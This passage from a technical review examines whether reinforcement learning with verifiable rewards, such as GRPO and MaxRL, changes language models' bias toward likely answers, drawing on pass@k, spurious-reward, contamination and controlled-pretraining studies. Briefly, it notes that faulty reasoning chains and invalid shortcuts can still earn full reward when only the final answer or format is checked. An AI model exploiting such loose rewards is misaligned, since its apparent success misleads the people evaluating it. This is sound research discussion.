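With expected reward or GRPO, the gap grows even in log-odds, because training has little to reinforce on a question the model rarely gets right. With ln p as the objective, the gap almost disappears. Mroueh's formula gave a narrower gap for GRPO from the same two starting points, because he assumed a penalty and let each round run to its optimum. Whether GRPO preserves or removes the gap therefore depends on the length of training and the penalty.

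If training continued forever, the unlikely question would also reach 100% in every row. Davis and Recht similarly argue that if a model is expressive enough, all these functions have the same best solution, in which every answer is correct. They see no reason to prefer any of them to p, and they warn that the practical effect on a set of questions is hard to guess.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for ln p, on the grounds that this is the standard objective in ordinary supervised learning. The argument starts from the expansion

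$$\ln p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where (1−p)ᵏ is the chance that k samples all fail. Maximizing expected reward amounts to keeping only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, keeps more terms as the number of samples grows. In practice, it needs only a small change to the program, which divides by the group's average reward where GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

A limited number of samples weakens this emphasis on hard questions. With 16 samples per question and a pass rate of 1%, the effective weight falls from 100 to about 14 for MaxRL and from 10 to about 3.7 for GRPO. Neither method can learn from a group with no successes.

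The first experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* used image classification, where a program can compute ln p exactly. Training on expected reward made no meaningful progress from low initial pass rates, even with many samples per image. MaxRL closely followed exact training on ln p once it had enough samples. This supports the calculation that expected reward gives little weight to questions with few successes.

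The researchers also trained small models on a million mazes and tested them on 256 others. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than a standard expected-reward method with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook both alternatives after about 30 passes through the data.

MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks when used to train Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. During training, the MaxRL models produced at least one correct sample for a larger share of the questions. GRPO and the expected-reward method tended to push pass rates toward 0% or 100%, whereas MaxRL left more questions in between.

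None of these experiments varied output probability. A maze can have a low pass rate because the route is long, even if the solution contains no unlikely text. The results are good evidence that the choice of objective affects which questions improve, but they don't show that MaxRL would reduce likelihood bias.

### Updates that favour likely outputs

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, argue that this kind of training strengthens what the base model already favours. On average, the contribution of an output y to an update is

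$$A(y)\,\pi(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)$$

where A(y) is its advantage and the last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more probable. Because π(y) multiplies the update, a correct output with low probability contributes little. If two outputs are both correct, the more probable one gains more.

Penalising wrong answers can add to the effect. When training lowers the probability of a wrong output, the other outputs become more probable. If one of them is already much more probable than the rest, it gains most of the probability, whether or not it is correct. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated both effects in a toy problem with 50 possible actions. When two actions were correct and one started out more probable, reinforcement learning increasingly favoured that one. Training on the logarithm of each correct action's probability made the two equally probable.

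The factor π(y) measures how often an output is sampled. It doesn't shrink the step when the output is sampled, and GRPO makes that step larger for a rare success. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) also found that training rarely reinforced low-probability correct solutions. It attributes this to the optimizer, the algorithm that turns these contributions into parameter changes, rather than to GRPO's objective, which does not itself favour likely solutions. Its remedy reduces the reward for correct answers by up to a quarter, and reduces it most for the most probable answer in the group.

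To look for the effect in language models, Nguyen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with 8 samples per problem and no KL penalty. As training went on, the base model assigned increasingly high probability to the trained model's outputs, as measured by perplexity. The trained model also came to assign lower probability to the base model's outputs, including correct ones.

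In the same study, accuracy rose on problems where the base model had already given its correct solutions a relatively high probability, and fell on problems where that probability had been low. This is the closest result so far to a test of whether reasoning training favours likely answers, and it suggests that training widens the gap between likely and unlikely ones.

The study by Nguyen and colleagues has two weaknesses as evidence about likelihood bias. They measured the probability of a solution given the problem, so a solution may have been unlikely because the model understood the problem poorly. They also chose the problems by how much the model's accuracy on them changed, so some of the declines may be due to chance.

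If the declines are real, optimizing each question separately can't explain them, since every function listed above rises with the pass rate. Nguyen and colleagues attribute them to interference, in which learning to solve one problem makes correct solutions to another less likely. For example, the Qwen models originally solved some problems by writing Python code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and the models switched to it almost entirely. Code had worked better on the Minerva benchmark, and accuracy fell on the problems there that the models had previously solved with code. Overall accuracy on Minerva still rose, from 17% to 24% for the smaller Qwen model.

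### When training carries over to other questions

The same mathematics allows for helpful effects between questions. If a small update rewards output y to question x, Nguyen and colleagues show that the log-probability of another output y′ to question x′ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\ln\pi(y'\mid x')$$

where η is the size of the training step. The product of the two gradients is positive when the same parameter changes would make both outputs more probable, and negative when they conflict. It would be zero for every pair of different questions if questions were independent, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them.

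The main objection to predicting the gap from the formula for a single question is that training may teach a general procedure, such as copying out decoded letters exactly, which can improve answers to questions that never earned a reward. The maze experiments show that training can carry over, since the researchers tested the models on mazes that were not in the training set. But the likelihood gap shrinks only if the procedure helps more with unlikely answers than with likely ones.

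One way to express this is to add a weight w to the earlier equation for a choice between a right answer and a wrong one:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{\text{fit of right answer}}{\text{fit of wrong answer}} + w\,\ln\frac{\text{prior of right answer}}{\text{prior of wrong answer}}$$

If training halves w for every question, it halves the part of the log-odds gap that comes from the prior, including on questions outside the training set.

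Whether rewards would lower w depends on the training questions and on how good the model already is. In Prabhakar and colleagues' test of GPT-4 with a shift of 4, the model had a habit of overriding the letters it had decoded. It got 27 more of 100 likely words right than it would have by copying the letters exactly, but 13 fewer of 100 unlikely ones. By a rough calculation, if a model like this trained on a mixture of likely and unlikely words, rewards would favour the habit unless more than about two-thirds of the words were unlikely.

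But the habit of overriding its chain was useful only because most of GPT-4's chains contained mistakes. Overriding a correct chain always loses a correct answer, and GPT-4 sometimes did so even when the word was likely. So once a model decodes reliably, rewards on ordinary words alone would discourage the habit. The gap would also shrink on unlikely words the model had never trained on if it learned to copy the letters in its chain whatever they spelled, but not if it learned to copy them only when they spelled a familiar word.

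## Trained models compared with their base models

With open models, researchers can compare the same model before and after reasoning training, which McCoy and colleagues could not do with o1-preview. Anyone can download both versions and sample from them thousands of times. Researchers have made this comparison repeatedly since early 2025, mostly on mathematics problems.

Most of these studies measure how likely the base model was to produce the whole chain of thought and answer, given the question. They do not measure output probability, which is how likely the answer is as text, apart from the task. The two can differ widely. A base model that decodes rot-13 well gives "chanted" a high probability when the ciphertext decodes to it, even though "changed" is more likely in that sentence. A base model that misunderstands a question may give a low probability to the correct answer, even if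 that answer is a common word like "yes".

Evidence that training favours solutions the base model already favoured does not by itself show that training favours likely text. If training only strengthens existing preferences, it strengthens both the model's tendency to read the problem well and its bias toward likely text. The effect on any one answer then depends on which of the two influenced that answer more.

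### Accuracy with one attempt and with many

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and a large k shows whether a model can reach a correct answer even rarely.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average accuracy is 5.5%. In 256 attempts, it almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0.1%, average accuracy rises to 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts falls to 23%. Average pass@256 therefore falls from 96% to 61%.

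In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models from several sources. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that other groups had trained using GRPO, giving both the same prompt and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming and visual mathematics problems, though the starting models there had already had some further training.

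The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
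| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The total loss of 5 points is about twice its standard error, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The loss also depends on the algorithm, since three of the five alternatives to GRPO that the researchers tried ended slightly above the base model's 69.1%.

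Some researchers call the main effect an improvement in sampling efficiency, and others call it sharpening. Both terms mean that training moves probability onto answers the base model already favoured, without adding answers the base model could not produce. The lists of problems each model solved support this. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved. The trained models may have missed some problems by chance, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts could easily miss it in another run.

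Yue and colleagues then measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. They picked two AIME problems at random, had each model write 16 solutions per problem, and computed the base model's perplexity on them. The perplexities of the trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, so they were text the base model was quite likely to write. Nguyen and colleagues found the same shift toward lower perplexity on many more problems.

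Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is a coarse measure for this purpose because it averages over tokens. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. Writing "chanted" instead of "changed" would make a similarly small difference. So a trained model could overcome its likelihood bias at the one word that matters and still produce solutions that look typical of the base model.

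Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought had a different effect. The fine-tuned model beat its base model at every number of attempts. So the method that most clearly added new solutions was a form of next-word prediction, the kind of training that McCoy and colleagues blame for the bias.

### Lucky guesses

A large k also gives a model many chances to guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the chains themselves. Among the hardest problems the base model solved, they found at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case.

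In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that guessing explains much of the base models' success. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the reasoning in each attempt several times. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it on 17,000 mathematics problems.

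The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed well ahead on the stricter measure for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier tests. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because many of Minerva's problems are in physics and the training set had only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

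The result depends on the judge, which might more readily pass chains written in the style of reasoning models. The researchers reduced this risk by reading cases where the base model had correct answers but no chain that passed. They needed no judge for programming, because a wrong program rarely passes all the tests. AceReason-Nemotron-7B scored higher than its starting model on most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on the same benchmark with other models, so the training recipe seems to matter.

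For likelihood bias, whether a model guesses or reasons its way to correct answers matters more than how many it gets right. A guess is lucky when the model's prior happens to favour the correct answer. If training replaces lucky guesses with valid reasoning, the model depends less on its prior, even though pass@k may fall.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem on why a reward for the answer alone should improve the reasoning. Let c be the share of chains that are correct, a the chance of a correct answer after a correct chain, and b the chance after a wrong one. The average reward in a large group is ca + (1−c)b. Subtracting it from a and from b, and dividing by the standard deviation σ as GRPO does, gives the average advantage of each kind of chain:

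$$\text{correct chains: } \frac{(1-c)(a-b)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong chains: } \frac{-c\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

Training that rewards right answers favours correct reasoning chains on average if they lead to the right answer more often than wrong chains do. GPT-4's results on the cipher meet this condition. At a shift of 13, it gave the right answer after 94% of correct chains and 65% of wrong ones when the word was likely, and after 44% and 23% when the word was unlikely. A model that behaved like this would learn to write better chains from rewards for its answers, even though its bias toward likely text led it to the right answer after most wrong chains when the word was likely.

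Chains of thought that reach a correct answer through faulty steps also earn a full reward. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a base model may have biases from pretraining that lead it to produce such chains, and that training could then reinforce those biases. In their run, the model came to answer most training questions correctly on every attempt, after which GRPO provided no further training signal on those questions. Yet for a typical question of this kind, only about 70% of the chains were free of errors.

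### Likely and unlikely proofs of the same theorem

*Rewarding the Unlikely* looks at individual solutions. The researchers took DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model already trained on example proofs, and trained it further with GRPO to write proofs in Lean, using 9,600 theorems and 32 attempts at each. A program can check every step of a Lean proof, so a faulty proof can't earn a reward by luck. On 200 other theorems, the trained model did much better than the original when both had up to 16 attempts at each theorem, but worse when both had several hundred.

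For each of the first 800 training theorems, the researchers ranked the attempted proofs by their probability under the original model, then checked whether training had made each correct proof more probable. The higher a correct proof ranked, the more often training had raised its probability. The lowest-ranked correct proofs almost never became more probable.

This test compares proofs of the same theorem, so the theorem's difficulty can't explain the result. That makes it better evidence of a preference for likely solutions than a comparison between problems. Length may still explain part of the result. A proof's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long proofs tend to rank low whatever they contain.

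The main correction lowers the reward for likely proofs. A second correction is to update the model several times on each batch of samples. The early updates move the probabilities of likely proofs to the limit GRPO sets on each change, and the later updates then act mostly on unlikely proofs.

With both corrections and a stronger KL penalty, training reinforced unlikely proofs more often than likely ones. During one pass through the 9,600 theorems, the model solved 8,065, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO and 7,707 without training. In a larger run, the corrected method solved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the original model. The tradeoff was slightly lower accuracy with one or two attempts. The stronger penalty alone only prevented the decline at high numbers of attempts.

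These results suggest that the preference for likely solutions comes from details of the training recipe, which developers can change, rather than from rewards as such. The choice between rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones may also matter. According to *CoRPO* (2025), researchers have improved pass@k at every k by penalising wrong answers without rewarding correct ones, whereas rewarding only correct answers made outputs less varied. The benefit from penalties is in tension with Nguyen and colleagues' toy problem, in which penalties moved probability toward the output that was already most likely.

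The Lean proofs were short, nearly all under 512 tokens. *Rewarding the Unlikely* cautions that GRPO may behave differently in models that write long chains of thought that include planning and second attempts.

### Training with random and incorrect rewards

If training mainly strengthens existing preferences, it might work even when the rewards carry no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changing only the rule for giving rewards. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and gained the following after 300 steps.

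| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random and incorrect rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

The researchers traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason in Python code, even though it can't run the code. It used code in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. This tendency can't account for the whole gain, because if every answer had contained code and the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of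 the gain from random rewards.

The first version of the paper left the mechanism open. In a later version, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's limit on each update, which can strengthen behaviour that was already probable. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so without the limit the pushes should cancel out. If the limit is 20% in either direction, training stops pushing a token at 90% down once it reaches 72%, but the limit never stops the token from rising, because 20% above 90% is more than 100%. The likely token therefore gains on balance, whereas a token at 1% is limited in both directions, at 0.8% and 1.2%.

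Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose instead that Qwen had already seen the test questions. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

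They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, with answers such as 8586.00036544592. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

Wu and colleagues also found that part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from testing the base model with the official chat format, which adds markers around a question and greatly lowered the base model's score. Much of the improvement from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only brought the score back to about the level that the base model reached without the format.

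The evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500 is strong, and it fits Shao and colleagues' results on AIME. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers each added about 10 points on the 2024 problems, some of which Qwen could complete from memory. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

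The evidence that memorization explains everything is weaker. A general habit such as writing code may help with competition problems but not with long arithmetic, so the arithmetic test can't distinguish a remembered answer from a useful habit. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside Qwen models. It treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the memorization it was trying to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. It argues against contamination only in the problems it used for training, so the test questions could still have leaked.

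Under either explanation, training strengthened something that pretraining had made probable, without any information about whether it was correct. Reasoning training could increase likelihood bias in this way, and the strengthening happened with a standard algorithm. The arithmetic results suggest that training might instead reduce the bias, because correct rewards improved accuracy even on very unlikely answers such as 8586.00036544592. But the test had no matching problems with likely answers, so it doesn't show whether training would narrow any accuracy gap between the two.

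Memorization may also explain part of the pass@k results, since a base model that half remembers an answer may recall it in one of 256 attempts. It can't explain all of them, because the base models also overtook the trained ones on Minerva, where Qwen2.5-7B completed under 1% of the truncated questions, compared with 21% on MATH-500.

### Longer training and the results of 2026

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that earlier studies stopped training too soon. They report that prolonged reinforcement learning uncovers strategies that base models can't reach "even under extensive sampling". According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* suggests that earlier training covered a single subject and ended before real exploration could begin, but it also found some loss in pass@k.

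Training length alone is unlikely to explain the gains in *ProRL*, if they are real. In the Omni-MATH experiment, pass@256 got worse as training went on, although 450 steps may still be too few. The gains probably depend on other parts of the *ProRL* method, such as a wider range of tasks.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be right. It argues that training improves simple steps the base model can already do, which lets the trained model produce long solutions that the base model could not. For instance, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises that to 95% per step, the model completes 36% of them. In a test with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would usually seem unable to find the solution. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*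 (2026) likewise cites evidence that models learn to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is unclear how far they can learn entirely new ones.

The newest measurements of pass@k differ from earlier ones. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested OLMo-2-1B at 13 checkpoints during its training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take this as support for sharpening, because the model could already solve nearly all the problems. But the share of problems it failed in all 256 attempts fell by 44%, while its failure rate on the first attempt fell by only 8%. Sharpening alone probably would not help most with the problems the model almost never solved.

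The same study used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. A probe could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at the token that gives the final answer, but did little better than chance on the reasoning steps. GPT-4's likelihood bias on ciphers also acted at the final answer. But the probe result comes from one small model, and it doesn't show what changed at that token.

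*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and became active later, which it presents as evidence of something new. But most of the features it studied were already present in the base model and only grew stronger. A new internal feature also doesn't show that the model can write solutions it couldn't write before.

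A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes a consensus that training sharpens a model's choices on problems the base model already solves, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of the base model's ability. The evidence fits this view better than it fits either side's original claim. None of these studies sorted problems by output probability, so they don't show which effect applies to problems with unlikely answers.

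### What sharpening would do to the bias

If training only sharpened a model's probabilities, a simple way to model the effect would be to raise each probability to the fourth power and rescale them to add up to one. With two options, one at 60% would rise to 84% and the other would fall from 40% to 16%.

A hypothetical base model decodes seven-letter words one letter at a time. For each letter, it chooses between the right letter and one wrong letter, and is right 90% of the time. When every letter in the chain is right, it copies a likely word correctly 95% of the time but an unlikely word only 40% of the time, because it is biased toward familiar words. For simplicity, this example assumes that a wrong chain never leads to the right answer.

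| | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with all seven letters right | 48% | 99.9% |
| Final accuracy on likely words | 45% | 99.9% |
| Final accuracy on unlikely words | 19% | 16% |

Sharpening makes the decoding almost perfect for both likely and unlikely words, because the correct letter was already the most probable choice at every step. At the final step, where the model copies out the decoded word, it mostly replaced unlikely words with a likely wrong one, and sharpening makes it do so more often. The accuracy gap between likely and unlikely words therefore grows from 26 points to 83. If the model had instead copied unlikely words correctly 60% of the time, the same sharpening would have raised its accuracy on them from 29% to 83%. The effect depends on whether the correct answer or the likely wrong one was more probable before training.

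Rewarding correct answers does more than sharpen the model, meaning make its likely outputs likelier, because a miscopied word gets no reward. Even at 19% accuracy, a group of 16 samples would contain a correct answer 97% of the time, so training on unlikely words would push the model toward copying them exactly. Sharpening is more likely to do harm on questions unlike any in the training set, and on those where the correct answer is so improbable that no sample contains it.

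## Models pretrained on known data

Researchers can compare a trained model with its base model to see what the training changed, but they usually don't know what data the base model was pretrained on. McCoy and colleagues had to estimate from C4 how common each shift cipher was in GPT-4's training data. Rare tasks, such as sorting in reverse, may also be harder for reasons other than rarity. A performance gap between a common task and a rare one in a commercial model therefore shows only that rarity and performance are correlated.

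Researchers who build the pretraining data themselves can test whether a task's frequency in that data still affects models after reinforcement learning. They train several models from scratch, vary only how often the task appears, and then give every model the same reinforcement learning. If the models then differ by more than chance would explain, the task's frequency caused the difference. However, such models are usually small, and at least part of their training text is artificial.

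### How much exposure reinforcement learning needs

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tests the effect of task frequency most directly. Its models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems. The generator chooses quantities and the operations that link them, then puts the problem into words, so the same calculation can be about animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The number of operations, from 2 to 20, sets the difficulty.

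In the main experiment, most of the pretraining problems were about zoos and covered the full range of difficulty. Problems about schools had only two operations and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. Each model then received the same GRPO training on about 200,000 problems with up to 20 operations, half about zoos and half about schools. A solution counted as correct only if the answer and every step were right.

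Models with no exposure or 0.1% exposure did not learn to solve the harder school problems. Models with 1% exposure learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and the paper reports gains of up to 60 points in pass@128. In the models with minimal exposure, the average reward did not rise during training, which is what one would expect if almost every sample failed.

The researchers didn't test any share between 0.1% and 1%, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. Two further experiments show that the threshold also depends on what the rare problems contain and on which problems earn rewards.

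| School problems in pretraining | Operations in those problems | School problems in reinforcement learning | Transfer to school problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1% | 2 | 50% | Failed |
| 1% or 10% | 2 | 50% | Strong, up to 20 operations |
| 0.1% | 2 to 20 | 0% | Substantial |
| 1% | 2 | 0% or 1% | Minimal |
| 1% | 2 | 10% | Strong |

When the rare problems covered every level of difficulty, 0.1% was enough, even if reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When they covered only the simplest level, 1% was enough if school problems made up at least a tenth of the reinforcement learning data. In that case, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points. Reinforcement learning on common tasks alone may therefore do little for a rare variant that the base model was trained on only in its simplest form.

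These results show that reinforcement learning can greatly improve performance on a rare task, but they don't show that it closes the gap with a common task. Two tasks can have the same pass@128 and very different first-attempt accuracy.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining problems that were hard, meaning that they required 7 to 10 operations. They then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Models that had seen more hard problems in pretraining did better both before and after reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning was largest when an intermediate share of the pretraining problems, 20%, were hard, and it exceeded 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning therefore did not erase the effect of what was common in pretraining, although the rare problems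 here were also harder.

### A correct method that is rare in the data

A task can be common even though good solutions to it are rare. Internet text contains many questions followed by only an answer, and far fewer followed by the steps that lead to it. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with a task called parity, in which the model reads a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product.

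Flipping any one number flips the answer, so seeing only part of the list doesn't help a model predict it. Theorists believe that a neural network needs exponentially many examples to learn to answer in one step. The task becomes easy if the model writes out the running product after each number. The researchers therefore mixed short examples containing only the answer with long ones containing all the running products.

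The researchers pretrained a model on lists of 50 numbers, with long examples making up 25% of the data. When they always took the model's most probable next token, it gave short answers and was right half the time, no better than guessing, even after more than 10 million examples. They then switched to GRPO with a reward for the final answer, and accuracy rose to 100% almost immediately as the model began to write out the running products.

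The model had already learned the long method. When the researchers sampled from it, it used that method 25% of the time and was always right. The other 75% of its answers were short guesses, half of them right, which gives an overall accuracy of 62.5%. If the model now trains only on its own correct answers, long ones make up 0.25/0.625, or 40%, of the new training data. In general, if long answers have a share p before a round of such training, their share afterwards is

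$$p' = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This is the same as doubling the odds p/(1−p) in every round. Once p passes 1/3, the long method is the most probable continuation and the model solves every problem. The next table gives the number of rounds the formula implies.

| Long examples in pretraining | Rounds needed to pass 1/3 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1 |
| 5% | 4 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 9 |
| One in a million | 19 |

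The number of rounds grows slowly, but each round takes more samples when the method is rare, because the model has to produce some long answers before it can learn from them. For a simplified model made of linear predictors, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the total amount of training stays manageable as long as the share of long examples does not shrink exponentially with the length of the list, d. The share may shrink like 1/d, 1/d² or any other fixed power of 1/d, but not like 1/2ᵈ. For 50 numbers, 1/d² is one example in 2,500, whereas 1/2ᵈ is about one in 10¹⁵. The theorem covers only how the share may shrink as lists grow, and does not set a minimum share for lists of a given length.

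The odds double because the long method is right twice as often as a guess. If the long method had success rate a and guessing had success rate b, each round would multiply the odds by a/b. With equal success rates, the long method would stay as rare as in pretraining. Rewards make a rare kind of text more common only if it is correct more often than the common kind.

Pretraining also has to go far enough for the long method to work. When the researchers switched to GRPO too early, the answers sometimes grew longer without becoming correct.

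### Solutions that the base model almost never wrote

In the parity experiment, the pretraining data contained complete examples of the method. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning can also assemble methods that were not in the pretraining data.

The training data came from an invented grammar in which each of 20 letters can expand into one or more longer strings. If a expands into "bc" and c into "ae", then "bae" contracts to "bc" and then to "a". The model was pretrained on long chains of single expansions and contractions, mostly without any goal. In reinforcement learning, it had to contract a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would always exceed this limit.

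The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Its average success rate on them was therefore probably below one in 10,000. After GRPO training on problems from only the three easier groups, the model could solve problems in the two hardest groups within 16 attempts.

It did so by taking shortcuts. Some combined successive steps, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a", and others made several independent contractions at once. The first kind began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single contractions at about 12,500. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts, so this is evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpening.

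The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so an invalid shortcut could also earn it. The researchers compared GRPO, which learns from both successful and failed attempts, with a simpler method that trains only on successful ones. The simpler method copied many invalid steps along with the valid ones. Suppose a bad step appears in one of two successful attempts and in both of two failed ones. GRPO makes the step less likely because it is more common among the failures. The simpler method trains the model to copy both successful attempts in full, including the bad step.

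The researchers also varied how strongly the pretraining generator favoured contractions, which made them both more common and more likely to follow one another. Models with more contractions in their data found shortcuts earlier. The researchers then built a control dataset with the same number of contractions as one of these datasets, but spread out so that fewer occurred in a row. The model trained on it found far fewer shortcuts and behaved much like a model that had seen fewer contractions. Counting how often an operation occurs, as with cipher shifts in C4, may therefore miss part of what prepares a model for reinforcement learning.

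### Model size as another explanation

Larger models may do better on rare tasks even without reasoning training. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two made-up tasks into this text at controlled frequencies.

In both tasks, each of 100 arbitrary words had a secret value from 0 to 99. In one, the model saw two words and had to predict whether the first had the lower value. In the other, it had to add the two values and give the word whose value matched the last two digits of the sum. At the lowest frequency, one example appeared in every ten batches of training data, or about 5,000 in a full run. The researchers held out half of all possible word pairs for testing, so a model could not succeed by memorizing.

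Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones and also got the unseen pairs right. Training included no reinforcement learning.

The proposed explanation is competition for space. In a simplified mathematical version, a network of width N can hold N features, and training fills the places in order of

$$\text{usefulness} = \text{frequency of the task} \times \text{how much the feature helps with it}$$

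Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each task have benefits of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's usefulness is its benefit multiplied by its task's share of the data. The first four features of the common task then have a usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, all above the 0.05 of the rare task's best feature. A network with room for only four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task however long it trains, but a network with room for five begins to learn it.

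The researchers also found that small models partly learned a rare task each time it appeared and then lost it while training on other text. To test this in the OLMo models, they inserted the same total number of examples in larger groups further apart, and the models learned the task less well.

Scale is therefore a plausible alternative explanation whenever a newer reasoning model beats an older model on rare tasks. o1-preview's nearly equal scores on common and rare variants may be partly due to a larger base model or more pretraining. Scale doesn't explain the results of Zhang and colleagues or Tsilivis and colleagues, because in their experiments the same model improved on a rare task or began to use a rare method after training with rewards. Reasoning training and scale can both help, and Huang and colleagues present their explanation as one of several that may all be true. They also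 suggest that making a task more common in the data may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger.

### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

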